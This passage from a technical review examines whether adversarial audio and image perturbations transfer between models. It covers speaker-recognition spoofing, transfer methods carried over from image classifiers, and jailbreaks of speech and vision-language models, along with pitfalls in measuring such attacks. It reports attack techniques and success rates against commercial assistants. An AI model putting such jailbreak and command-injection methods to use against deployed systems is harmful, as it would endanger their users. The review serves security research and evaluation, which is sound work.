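The review also reports that audio optimised on Kaldi for two more phrases worked on services from Google and Microsoft. That attack used both noise and momentum, which carries part of each optimisation step into the next, so this result doesn't show the effect of noise alone either.

Some evidence goes against the link. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a test of *CommanderSong* audio on its own surrogate, Kaldi, with only the number of audio steps between predictions changed. None of the audio transferred. If the test included the noise-trained songs, they could survive being played in a meeting room but not a small change in how the model divided up time. For recognisers, audio prepared to survive distortion has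 sometimes transferred, but neither of the studies behind this claim shows that the preparation was the cause.

### Speaker recognition

*QFA2SR* provides the missing comparison, but for a different task, speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. A speaker-recognition system turns a recording into a vector, compares it with vectors from people who have registered their voices, and accepts a match if the similarity is above a threshold. The attacker alters one person's recording so that the system accepts it as another's.

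The attack combines a choice of loss function, an ensemble of surrogates and a step called time-frequency corrosion, which applies eight kinds of random change. Five alter the waveform by adding echo, adding noise, changing the speed, removing short stretches of sound or removing single frequencies. The other three stretch or mask parts of the spectrogram.

One experiment isolates the effect of corrosion by using one surrogate and one target. Both are x-vector systems, a common design, but they differ in training data, acoustic features and scoring method. The table shows how often 1,000 altered recordings passed as a chosen person when the attacker and the target had registered that person with different recordings.

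| Random change during optimisation | Success on the target |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7% |
| Echo | 36.3% |
| Noise | 40.6% |
| Speed | 38.1% |
| Removing stretches of sound | 36.1% |
| Removing single frequencies | 31.0% |
| Stretching the spectrogram in time | 26.3% |
| Masking time | 27.8% |
| Masking frequencies | 35.6% |
| All eight, combined | 64.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than anything from speech recognisers. The limit on each sample was the same throughout, and where the paper reports average loudness, corrosion raised it by less than half a decibel. Loudness therefore can't explain most of the gain, though it might in *CommanderSong*.

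The exact percentages are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the strength of each random change on the same pair of models and the same recordings that they then used to measure the benefit. For stretching in time, the eight settings they tried gave between 23.7% and 26.3%, so the gain in the table could be luck. The combined result is far too large to dismiss in this way, and the attack also improved on commercial services that had played no part in the tuning. Adding corrosion to an ensemble of four surrogates raised success from 12.5% to 27.4% on TalentedSoft, from 21.6% to 39.5% on iFLYTEK, from 27.8% to 61.9% on Microsoft Azure and from 23.5% to 66.0% on Jingdong. (The last two figures are for verifying a speaker who says a set phrase, and the others are for picking out one of several registered people.)

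Random changes during optimisation can improve transfer considerably, but this doesn't show that transfer improves because the audio becomes better at surviving distortion. The results of the isolated experiment include success on the target but not how well each version survived distortion on the surrogate. If robustness were the cause, preparing for a wider range of changes should help more, at least up to a point. For speed, widening the range soon reduced transfer. When the random speeds stayed within 5% of normal, 38.1% of recordings transferred. At 15% the figure was 24.9%, about the same as with no speed change, and at 30% it was 10.0%. A likely reason is that a perturbation with a fixed size limit can't work at every speed at once. Still, the result shows that optimising for more robustness can reduce transfer, as it did with target P.

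Noise shows the opposite pattern. Very faint noise made no difference, at 23.4%, and noise between about half as loud as the voice and equally loud gave the best result. This fits the idea that an alteration has to be large enough to imitate a different model.

Another result suggests that an attack can transfer well without being generally robust. The complete attack, optimised on the other eight open systems in the study, succeeded on the x-vector target about 90% of the time. Reducing the sampling rate of the audio that reached the target cut success to about 11%. However, this evidence is limited because the change also harmed the system's performance on ordinary speech. Its rate of correctly recognising registered people fell from 97.2% to 44.8%.

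*QFA2SR* partly supports the 2021 claim that robustness matters more than similarity. Two of the open systems use the same 18-layer network, training data, acoustic features and scoring method, but audio optimised on one worked on the other only 0.5% or 1.2% of the time, depending on the direction. Similarity by these measures therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, but it still matters. Attacks optimised on the x-vector surrogate never worked on any of the four systems built on ResNet, a different kind of network, though the paper has no single-surrogate test of whether corrosion would have changed that. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), an earlier study of speaker recognition, also found that transfer became harder as the surrogate and target grew more different. Corrosion may mainly increase transfer that already exists.

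The benefit also depends on having exact gradients. *QFA2SR* added corrosion to FakeBob, an attack that estimates gradients from a system's scores, and success on Azure fell from 17.5% to 3.8%. The random changes made the estimates too unreliable, and taking many more samples helped little.

*QFA2SR* was tested under the hardest conditions in the first table, which combine an unseen model with playback in a room. From 1.5 metres away, it got past voice checks on Google Assistant 60% of the time, Apple's Siri 46% and Alibaba's TMall Genie 70%. These tests used the whole attack and allowed more than one attempt, so they don't show what corrosion contributed.

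### Speech language models

No published test on speech language models appears to compare how well audio transfers when it is optimised with and without random changes. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen and colleagues treat playback and transfer as separate problems. Their ten-target table varies the surrogate and the target, so it can't show whether simulated echo improves transfer. The random delays in their fixed-phrase attack may have helped it work on GPT-4o-Audio, but they didn't test this.

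Roh and colleagues' result comes closest to testing whether surviving distortion helps an attack transfer, and it doesn't support the link. But because none of their audio worked on another model, the result can't show whether preparing audio for compression would increase transfer between more closely related models, where some transfer already occurs. In speaker recognition, corrosion had its clearest success between closely related models.

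Gupta and colleagues give some reason to think the third premise could hold for jailbreaks. When they optimised audio on SALMONN without limiting its loudness, the perturbation contained a snippet of first-person speech with negative or sinister language. They also found that degrading their jailbreak audio didn't reliably stop it. All speech language models respond to speech, so a perturbation that contains words might affect other models as well as survive distortion. However, they tested only one model and suggest studying transfer in later work. They also note that optimised image jailbreaks transfer poorly between models.

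Even a large benefit in speaker recognition might not carry over to jailbreaks. A person's identity is present throughout a recording, so an attack can lose a stretch of sound or a band of frequencies and still raise the similarity score. A jailbreak, however, has to leave the request intelligible and get the model to begin a particular reply. In *QFA2SR*, the setting for removing stretches of sound that worked best in one speaker-recognition task reduced transfer in two others. If settings don't carry over between such similar tasks, there is little basis for predicting how they would work on a jailbreak.

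Random changes to the audio also don't reproduce differences in safety training between models. Qwen2-Audio, which seldom complied with audio optimised on other models, might resist an attack even if it kept working on another model across many different room acoustics.

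## Which transfer methods from images carry over to speech

Most methods for improving transfer come from research on image classifiers, which give a photograph one label, usually from a list of 1,000. Five have been especially influential: optimising against several models at once, adding momentum, randomly resizing the image, blurring the gradient, and matching a model's internal features. They depend on different assumptions, some of which hold better for speech than others.

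The original image results also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) optimised images on one of five classifiers and tested them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the images transferred when any wrong label counted as success, but at most 4% did when the classifier had to give a label chosen in advance. The image results below for momentum, resizing and blurred gradients are all for attacks where any wrong label counts as success. A jailbreak aims at a particular kind of answer, so large gains in those results are a poor guide to how well the same methods would work for jailbreaks.

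### Ensembles and momentum

Liu and colleagues then optimised each image against four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. The chosen label transferred 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which classifier they left out. The ensemble images were more distorted, with pixel values typically changed by about 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 23 for a single surrogate. The extra distortion probably doesn't explain the gain, because adding distortion to the single-surrogate images didn't help. On Clarifai, a commercial classifier, 18% of the ensemble images received a label close to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those optimised on one model.

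In the same study, the five classifiers' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another, even though transfer of a small perturbation depends on gradients pointing in similar directions. This may partly be because gradients that are almost perpendicular can still be much more aligned than unrelated directions. In an image with 150,000 pixel values, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero but be ten times as large. The perturbations were also too big for the gradient at the original image to predict their full effect well. Despite the differences in gradients, the boundaries between correct and incorrect labels lined up well across the models.

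An ensemble attack assumes that the target shares whatever the surrogates have in common. Liu and colleagues' classifiers had all learned the same labels from the same photographs. Speech recognisers vary more, but ZQ-Attack's success on online transcription services suggests that they have enough in common for some attacks to transfer.

The best way of combining image classifiers is harder to apply to speech. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared averaging the models' raw scores, probabilities and losses, and found that averaging raw scores worked best. Speech language models have different vocabularies from one another, so the attacker has to average their losses instead.

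Momentum addresses a different problem. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient at every step can settle on a perturbation that suits only that model. Dong, Liao and colleagues therefore kept a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁.

Here ∇L is the current gradient, ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. Each pixel then moves up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its entry in g. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. For images optimised on the classifier Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, momentum raised success from 22.8% to 48.8%, while success on the surrogate stayed at 100%. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports higher average success on image models with a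 version of momentum that adapts the size of each step.

Nothing in the formula is specific to images, so momentum should be the easiest of the five methods to use on speech. The best comparison comes from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. They optimised audio on Whisper-small to cause transcription errors, then tested it on four versions of the same model with extra training to resist adversarial audio. The averages over the four versions are:

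| Attack | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Plain gradient steps | 9.1% |
| Momentum | 16.7% |
| Momentum, with gradients also smoothed over nearby points | 33.7% |

These differences are sizeable, but loudness may account for some of them. For each attack, Liao and colleagues chose the strength that caused the most errors on the surrogate while keeping audio quality above a minimum. The targets are also very closely related to the surrogate.

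Many attacks on speech language models may already get some of the benefit of momentum through Adam, a popular optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients. A fair test of momentum would have to compare it with an optimiser that doesn't keep such an average.

### Resizing and blurring

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) enlarged the image by up to 10% at about half of the optimisation steps and added a blank border of random width. They reasoned that an attack can overfit to its surrogate much as a model can overfit to its training data, and that varied inputs help in both cases. The success rate of attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%, and reached 63.9% when momentum was also used.

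Xie, Zhang and colleagues distinguish their transfer method, which uses one random version of the image at each step, from that of Athalye and colleagues, which averages over several versions at each step and aims to survive distortion. The purposes do differ, but the methods are mathematically close, since one random version gives a rougher estimate of the same average.

Resizing relies on the altered image still showing the same thing and still giving a useful gradient. The nearest equivalent for speech is changing the speed and adding some silence. People can easily understand speech that is 10% faster, so the content is preserved, but it is less certain that the gradient stays useful. In speaker recognition, *QFA2SR* improved transfer with speeds within 5% of normal, but lost the benefit with a wider range.

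Resizing doesn't always help on images either. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested it with two kinds of surrogate and four unseen classifiers. Resizing raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with a surrogate trained to resist adversarial images. They tentatively suggest that resizing biases the gradient in both cases but also averages out noise, which helps less with the second surrogate because its gradient is much less noisy.

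Most public speech models have had no training against adversarial audio, so they may behave like the ordinary surrogate. This is a guess, because no published work appears to measure this kind of gradient noise in speech encoders. Jiang and Chen also found much smaller effects on tiny images, so results don't transfer directly even from one kind of image to another.

Blurring the gradient began as a way to reduce computation. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) wanted perturbations that worked wherever the image sat in the frame. Covering every shift of up to 10 pixels in each direction would take 441 gradients per step. For each shift, the attacker would move the image, calculate the gradient, move the gradient back and add it to an average. They assumed that a small shift barely changes the gradient,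 so they could replace the average with a single gradient blurred over neighbouring pixels.

An attack using four surrogates, momentum and random resizing had an average success rate of 62% against eight defended classifiers. Blurring the gradient raised the average to 82%.

The justification has a gap that matters for speech. Dong, Pang and colleagues checked that a classifier's loss changes little when the image shifts, but this isn't enough to make the shortcut accurate. If a classifier ignored shifts completely, its gradient would shift with the image, and shifting it back would recover the original gradient with no blur. The shortcut is accurate only if the shifted image is also nearly the same as the original pixel by pixel. This is often true of photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

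Nearby audio samples can differ greatly. At 16,000 samples a second, a 1,000 Hz tone goes from peak to trough in eight samples. Averaging a waveform's gradient evenly over 16 samples would remove its 1,000 Hz component, which is in the middle of the range that carries speech. Averaging might suit a spectrogram better, because its columns change more slowly, but averaging across frequency bands could merge features that distinguish one vowel from another. No published attack on speech appears to have tested this. Liao and colleagues study a translation-invariant method, but as one way to train Whisper-small to resist attacks.

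Speech models also use position differently. Many image classifiers average their features over the whole picture before assigning a label, so an object's location matters little. A speech language model processes its audio vectors in order, and even a short delay can change all of them. To remain effective under such delays, a perturbation has to work for many different sequences of vectors, which is probably a stricter requirement than tolerating a shift of a few pixels.

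### One label or a long answer

A classifier makes one decision. A speech language model, like Whisper's decoder, makes a decision for every token, and each one depends on the tokens before it. If the attacker wants a reply that opens with the tokens y₁, y₂ and y₃, the usual loss is

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | y₁, x) − log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x),

where x is the audio and any accompanying text. Every term after the first assumes that the model has already produced the tokens the attacker wanted. Suppose the attacker optimises for "Sure, here is", but the target starts with "I'm". The rest of the optimisation then prepared for a situation that never arises.

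Small losses in transfer also multiply across tokens. If the target model gives each of four opening tokens a probability of 80%, it produces the whole opening only 41% of the time. For the attack to succeed, the model must then continue, perhaps for hundreds of tokens, without returning to a refusal.

Long answers give the attacker an advantage because many different openings would work, so requiring one exact opening makes the attack unnecessarily hard.

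### Image jailbreaks on vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Like speech language models, they combine an encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. They also refuse requests, so they are a better guide to speech jailbreaks than image classifiers.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. They optimised single images to make a model answer many different harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and useful the replies were. The attack always worked on the models they had optimised against. The results on other models were very different:

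| Surrogates | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Other models | Little or no transfer |
| Eight assorted models | Models outside the ensemble | No transfer |
| One model | Same starting weights, additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model | Same model after three times as much training | About 40%, compared with 30% for no attack |
| One model | Same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
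| Eight close relatives | A ninth relative | Close to the maximum, except on the two-stage model |

For comparison, the score on the surrogate itself was about 87.5% in the third and fourth rows.

Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference in the first row. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three ensembles of eight surrogates, and each image jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one. Optimising against eight models at once evidently did very little to make the attack more general.

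In the last row, transfer did improve as the ensemble grew from one closely related model to two to eight. An ensemble can therefore refine an attack on a model family the attacker already has, but this is very different from transferring an attack to an unfamiliar closed model.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. A well-known text attack chooses 20 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Their images allow about 10 to the power of two million. Speech would have the same problem. If each of the 80,000 samples in a five-second clip could take only 1,000 values, there would still be 10 to the power of 240,000 possible perturbations.

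The number of possible perturbations can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' photographs also allowed a huge number, and their ensemble attacks still transferred. The way a model passes image features to its language model also seems to matter a great deal. Two-stage training adjusts the connecting network by itself before adjusting it together with the language model, and this small difference blocked transfer completely, even from eight closely related models. Speech language models have a similar adapter after the audio encoder, which may be one reason why perturbations in *GRM* mostly transferred poorly between models that all used a Whisper encoder.

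Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable image jailbreaks. They tested ensembles thoroughly but lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated optimisation.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, an attack that uses one surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B. It randomly moves, rotates and scales the image at each step and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Its loss rewards wording close in meaning to the desired reply rather than requiring exact tokens. The attack also changes the accompanying text to request steps and specify how the model should begin.

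The table shows how often four unseen open models gave a harmful answer to AdvBench requests. "Unconstrained image" means an image optimised without the random changes, the smoothing or a limit on extreme pixel values.

| Target | No attack | New prompt, no image | New prompt, unconstrained image | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
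| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the prompt accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. On the other three models, which almost always refused these requests without an attack, the image clearly mattered. The jailbreak therefore did transfer from a single surrogate, which weakens the case that vision-language models are inherently resistant to such transfer.

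The constraints also made a large difference, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that attackers need to constrain their attacks. But Cui and colleagues removed all the constraints at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from random transformations. Replacing the meaning-based loss with the usual loss also cut average success on these four models, from 57.6% to 40.2%.

The evidence on closed models is much thinner:

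| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

The percentages fit a test of about 50 requests, so the attack succeeded on five to seven more requests on each model. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the companies wouldn't block them. They also didn't test the new prompt without the image on these models. The prompt could account for some or all of the gain, given its effect on LLaVA-1.6 when used alone.

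Attacks with a different goal have much higher success rates on closed models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Cui and colleagues place that paper among attacks that change what a model recognises in an image. Such an attack might make a model describe a dog as a plane. Safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to describe planes, so the attack has no refusal to overcome. The speech equivalent would be making a model mishear a recording, which is useful to some attackers but isn't a jailbreak.

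With random transformations, UltraBreak's optimised images developed patterns resembling letters. Cui and colleagues think different models recognise these patterns because so many models learn to read text in images. Gupta and colleagues' audio, which contained a snippet of sinister speech, may be a counterpart in speech. If attacks transfer through readable or audible content, they depend less on quirks of the surrogate and more on abilities that developers deliberately give their models.

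### Changing features instead of samples

The fifth image method targets the surrogate's internal features rather than its final output. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) describes altering a picture of a dog until its activations at one layer of the surrogate resemble those for a picture of a plane. Well-trained networks tend to develop similar intermediate features, so another model may also classify the dog as a plane. Inkawhich reports beating competition-winning methods by over 30% at producing a chosen label.

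*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found that the depth of the chosen layer has a large effect on transfer, possibly because later layers are more specific to one model. The best layers separated the classes well without being too closely tied to the surrogate's output.

The audio encoder's output is a natural target in speech language models, and an attacker may have the encoder even when the language model is secret. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio this way. They recorded the encoder's output for a command spoken by a synthetic voice, then optimised one reusable perturbation that, when added to other people's speech, made the encoder produce nearly the same sequence of vectors. They used no gradients from the language model, which roughly halved the memory they needed.

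An attack counted as successful if the output matched the command exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. For the first command, common misspellings of "Qwen" also counted. The percentages are averages over 1,000 recordings from each of three speech collections that the researchers hadn't used for optimisation.

| Command | Success |
|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 72.8% |
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% |
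| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same maximum amplitude never worked, so the optimisation was responsible for the attack's success. But Ziv and colleagues tested only Qwen2-Audio, and they use "transfer" to mean success with new speakers and recordings, not with unseen models. They argue that the risk extends to closed products built on the same open encoder. This is plausible, particularly if the developers left the encoder unchanged, but they didn't test it.

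They also conclude that safety measures in or after the language model aren't enough to stop attacks on the encoder. The experiment doesn't test this, since the model wouldn't refuse any of the three commands. There is also reason to doubt it, because even a perfect match would only make the language model respond as if someone had spoken the target audio. If the model refuses a spoken request, it should refuse the perturbed recording too, unless the target audio is itself a working jailbreak.

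Liao and colleagues used features differently and did test unseen models. Their main attack passes speech through WavLM, an encoder trained on unlabelled audio, and perturbs the resulting features. A vocoder, a network that generates sound, then turns the features back into a waveform. They optimised the features so that Whisper-small would give the correct transcript a low probability.

| Recogniser | Relation to the surrogate | Word error rate under attack |
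|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | The surrogate itself | 75.4% |
| Whisper-large | Larger model in the same family | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Different family | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | Different family | 39.8% |

These rates are high for audio that people could still understand. Ten volunteers transcribed it with a word error rate of 5.5%. The attacks that worked directly on the waveform mostly had little effect on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. One of them reached 99.5% on Whisper-small, so the strongest attack on the surrogate did not transfer best.

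Rebuilding the speech alone doesn't explain the errors, at least on Whisper-small. Word error there was only 6.6% without the part of the loss that attacks the transcript, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings. A more useful control for transfer would apply a random change of the same size to the WavLM features and test the result on all four recognisers. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the roughly 40% error on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 depends on optimisation against Whisper. Both models also learned from unlabelled speech, as WavLM did, so they may be especially sensitive to changes in its features.

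The result still challenges the impression that Whisper and the wav2vec 2.0 family share little that an attacker can use. In the earlier experiments, short bursts of noise trained on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT had little effect on Whisper. Liao and colleagues went in the opposite direction and altered the whole utterance, so the two findings are compatible. Together, they suggest that what an attacker perturbs can matter as much as the choice of surrogate.

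However, this attack only makes models mishear speech. An attacker could try to optimise the same features for a compliant reply, but no one seems to have published a test of this.

In the final table, "No" means that no published test appears to measure what the method adds to the transfer of speech jailbreaks.

| Method | Condition it needs | Best speech evidence | Tested on speech jailbreaks? |
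|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of surrogates | The surrogates' common weaknesses extend to the target | ZQ-Attack got all ten commands through four online services, but one surrogate already did well on them | No |
| Momentum | Useful gradient directions recur from step to step | Liao and colleagues: 16.7% word error on resistant versions of the surrogate, compared with 9.1% without momentum; loudness not matched | No |
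| Random resizing and padding | The altered input keeps its meaning, and the surrogate's gradient is noisy enough to benefit | *QFA2SR*: random speed changes improved transfer, but in speaker recognition | No |
| Translation-invariant gradients | A slightly shifted input is nearly identical, point by point | None found | No |
| Matching encoder features | The target has the same encoder or a similar one | Ziv and colleagues: 73–93% on three set phrases, with no unseen model | No |
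| Perturbing features and rebuilding the audio | Different models rely on the same speech features | Liao and colleagues: 40–53% word error on three unseen recognisers | No |

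## How to tell a real gain in transfer from an artefact

Suppose an attacker adds more surrogates or random transformations to a speech jailbreak, and success on an unseen model rises from 10% to 20%. The aid may have caused the rise, but so might louder audio, extra attempts or a more generous judge. An evaluator can credit the aid only by comparing two attacks that are alike in everything else. For a target j,

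gain on j = success on j with the aid − success on j without it.

The two attacks being compared need the same requests, starting audio, desired reply, loudness, amount of computation, number of attempts and judge. The attacker may not use the target model j to build the audio or to choose which version to keep.

The evaluator also has to choose a single-surrogate baseline for an ensemble. Using the weakest member exaggerates the gain, while using the strongest is too strict, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one that was. The average over all the single-surrogate attacks is fairer, since an attacker could expect that result from picking a surrogate at random.

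### Loudness and extra attempts

Setting the same limit on every sample doesn't guarantee equal loudness, because one attack may push more samples to the limit than another. Volume can matter even without an optimised perturbation. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao et al., 2025) applied 20 ordinary edits to spoken requests. Making the first second ten times louder raised SALMONN-7B's share of harmful answers from 31.4% to 52.8%. An evaluator should therefore measure the loudness of the finished files and match the volume of both the speech and the perturbation across attacks.

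Extra attempts can have an even larger effect. If an attack works on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, any-of-ten success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Comparing this 40% with another attack's per-trial rate of 5% would suggest a 35-point gain, even though the two attacks are equally effective. Published comparisons can have a similar problem. Peng and colleagues prepared 18 versions of each request for one attack, 40 for another and 600 for a third. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 60% with 18 attempts and 87% with 40.

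Trying many edits on each request can raise the measured success rate even if the edits themselves don't help. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 13.3% of 262 unedited requests, with one attempt each. When the researchers tried 32 combinations of edits on every request, at least one worked for 48.8% of requests. This increase doesn't show that the edits weakened the model's safeguards, because 32 independent attempts would reach 48.8% even if each had only about a 2% chance of success. The edits could therefore have made each attempt much less likely to succeed. In a larger test of single edits, 19 of the 20 lowered the success rate against Qwen2-Audio. To find out whether the combinations helped, the researchers would also have had to submit each unedited recording 32 times.

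*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) compared randomly edited audio with repeated submissions of unedited audio, a control that the 32-edit test lacked. After 500 attempts, the success rate with edited audio was about three times as high on GPT-4o and nearly five times as high on Gemini Pro, so the edits clearly helped in that case. But when the researchers resubmitted audio that had worked, it worked again only about 15% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence that a file works reliably.

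### Edits that nobody optimised

An optimised perturbation is also an added sound, and some models are sensitive to almost any added sound. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful answers after speed and noise edits in Cheng and colleagues' test of explicitly harmful requests.

| Edit | SALMONN-7B | SALMONN-13B | Qwen2-Audio | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate with no edit* | *31.4%* | *31.3%* | *16.8%* | *0.7%* |
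| Half speed | +13.3 | +16.8 | −4.4 | +0.4 |
| One and a half times speed | +14.3 | −22.9 | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Crowd noise | +16.1 | +27.6 | −7.7 | +0.8 |
| Machine noise | +20.3 | +28.6 | −6.1 | 0 |
| White noise | +7.0 | +22.3 | −4.6 | 0 |

A recording of machinery raised SALMONN-13B's rate by 28.6 points. If an optimised perturbation raised it by the same amount, an evaluator would have no reason to think the optimisation had helped. SALMONN was also one of the ten targets in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*'s table, which had no random-noise condition. On GPT-4o-Audio, these edits changed the rate by less than two points. The researchers tested that model on only 262 explicit requests, so 0.7% is two requests and the largest rise is four more requests. A ten-point rise on GPT-4o-Audio would be much harder to attribute to ordinary noise.

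Echo can have an even larger effect. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, added sound effects to spoken requests in several languages and accents, without optimising the effects. They tested five models, and also measured how well Whisper-large-v3 could transcribe the results. These are the figures for ordinary American English, with harmful answers averaged over the five models:

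| Effect | Harmful answers | Whisper's word error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – |
| Imitation whispering | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Single echo | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Guitar reverberation | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Room reverberation | 27.7% | 37.7% |
| Railway reverberation | 28.4% | 47.6% |

(A few models have identical figures under two different effects, so some entries may be copying errors.)

The effects that produced the most harmful answers also made the speech hardest to transcribe. Reverberation may weaken refusals while leaving the request clear enough to answer, or the models may have misheard the request and said something else that the judge rated unsafe. The largest rise in harmful answers was 57.25 points, on MERaLiON, for Kenyan-accented English with room reverberation. Whisper's word error rate on those recordings was 101%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. MERaLiON's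 encoder is a fine-tuned version of an earlier Whisper, so it may have missed much of the request too. Roh and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings, but only for recordings with a single echo, where few words were lost.

An attack that adds echo or noise to its finished audio needs a control with the same echo or noise but no optimisation. An optimised perturbation also needs a control. If the control is random noise, it should match the perturbation's loudness and balance of frequencies, since a model may be sensitive to hiss but not to hum. Playing the perturbation backwards is a simple way to preserve both while disrupting its alignment with the speech.

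### Requests the target would answer anyway

Most audio jailbreaks leave the spoken request intelligible, so a lenient model may answer it even without the perturbation. Across the 12 models that Peng and colleagues tested, the success rate of plain spoken requests ranged from 3.3% on GPT-4o-Audio to 58.9% on LLaMA-Omni. A transferred attack with a 50% success rate would therefore be far above this baseline on GPT-4o-Audio but below it on LLaMA-Omni.

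Some researchers deal with this by excluding every request that the target answers without an attack. This can leave very few requests, as in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, and it doesn't fully remove the problem when a model's answers vary. Suppose a model answers each request 20% of the time, and an evaluator tries each request once and discards those the model answers. Each remaining request still has a 20% chance of being answered on the next attempt, and an 89% chance of being answered at least once in ten attempts. A useless attack given ten attempts per request would therefore appear to transfer very well. It is safer to keep all the requests and give the unperturbed recording as many attempts as the attack gets.

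Attacks that start from a spoken command, such as ZQ-Attack, need the same kind of control.

### Surrogates and relatives among the targets

Counting surrogates as targets can make a larger ensemble appear to transfer better when it doesn't. Suppose there are nine models, and every attack succeeds 100% of the time on the models used to build it and 10% of the time on the others. An attack built on one surrogate averages 20% over the nine models. An attack built on four averages 50%, though its success rate on unseen models is still 10%.

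Removing the surrogates from the average isn't enough if models that share their main components remain. Four of the ten open models in Peng and colleagues' benchmark use a large version of Whisper as their audio encoder, and two others use HuBERT. Testing on Qwen2-Audio after optimising on LLaMA-Omni changes the language model, but both models have encoders based on Whisper-large-v3. Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 instead have the language model in common, since both build on Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

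Roh and colleagues chose five models that all build on Whisper, partly because it handles many languages well. Agreement among these models is good evidence about Whisper-based models but much weaker evidence about speech language models in general.

### What the judge counts

A judge that looks only for refusals will count confused or evasive replies as successes. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Audio Jailbreak*. They started with spoken versions of text jailbreaks and searched for audio edits that made each model's reply less like a refusal. To keep the request intelligible, they limited the edits using transcript checks and human ratings. They scored the replies in several ways. The table compares the share with no refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, I can't", with the share that GPT-4o judged to violate a usage policy.

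| Model | No refusal phrase, before → after edits | Policy violation, before → after edits |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% |

The edits made all five models less safe by the refusal measure but safer by the policy measure. Relevance to the request also fell on every model, which suggests that some of the extra non-refusals were poor answers. However, a separate harmfulness score rose slightly on four of the five. The policy figures before editing match the averages for the whole benchmark, but the refusal figures don't, so the two sets of figures may cover different requests.

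The search rewarded edits for avoiding refusals, and they did avoid them. A method meant to improve transfer could also reduce refusals without getting the target model to provide what was requested, particularly if the attacker optimises for a compliant opening. The judge should therefore see the original request and decide whether the reply fulfils it.

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and each extra attempt gives it another chance to make one. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, about 10% of requests will have at least one false success in ten attempts. Hughes and colleagues reviewed all flagged replies by hand for this reason. People should also check a sample from every condition without knowing which attack produced each reply, because attacks that garble speech may change how often the judge is wrong.

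### How many requests are enough

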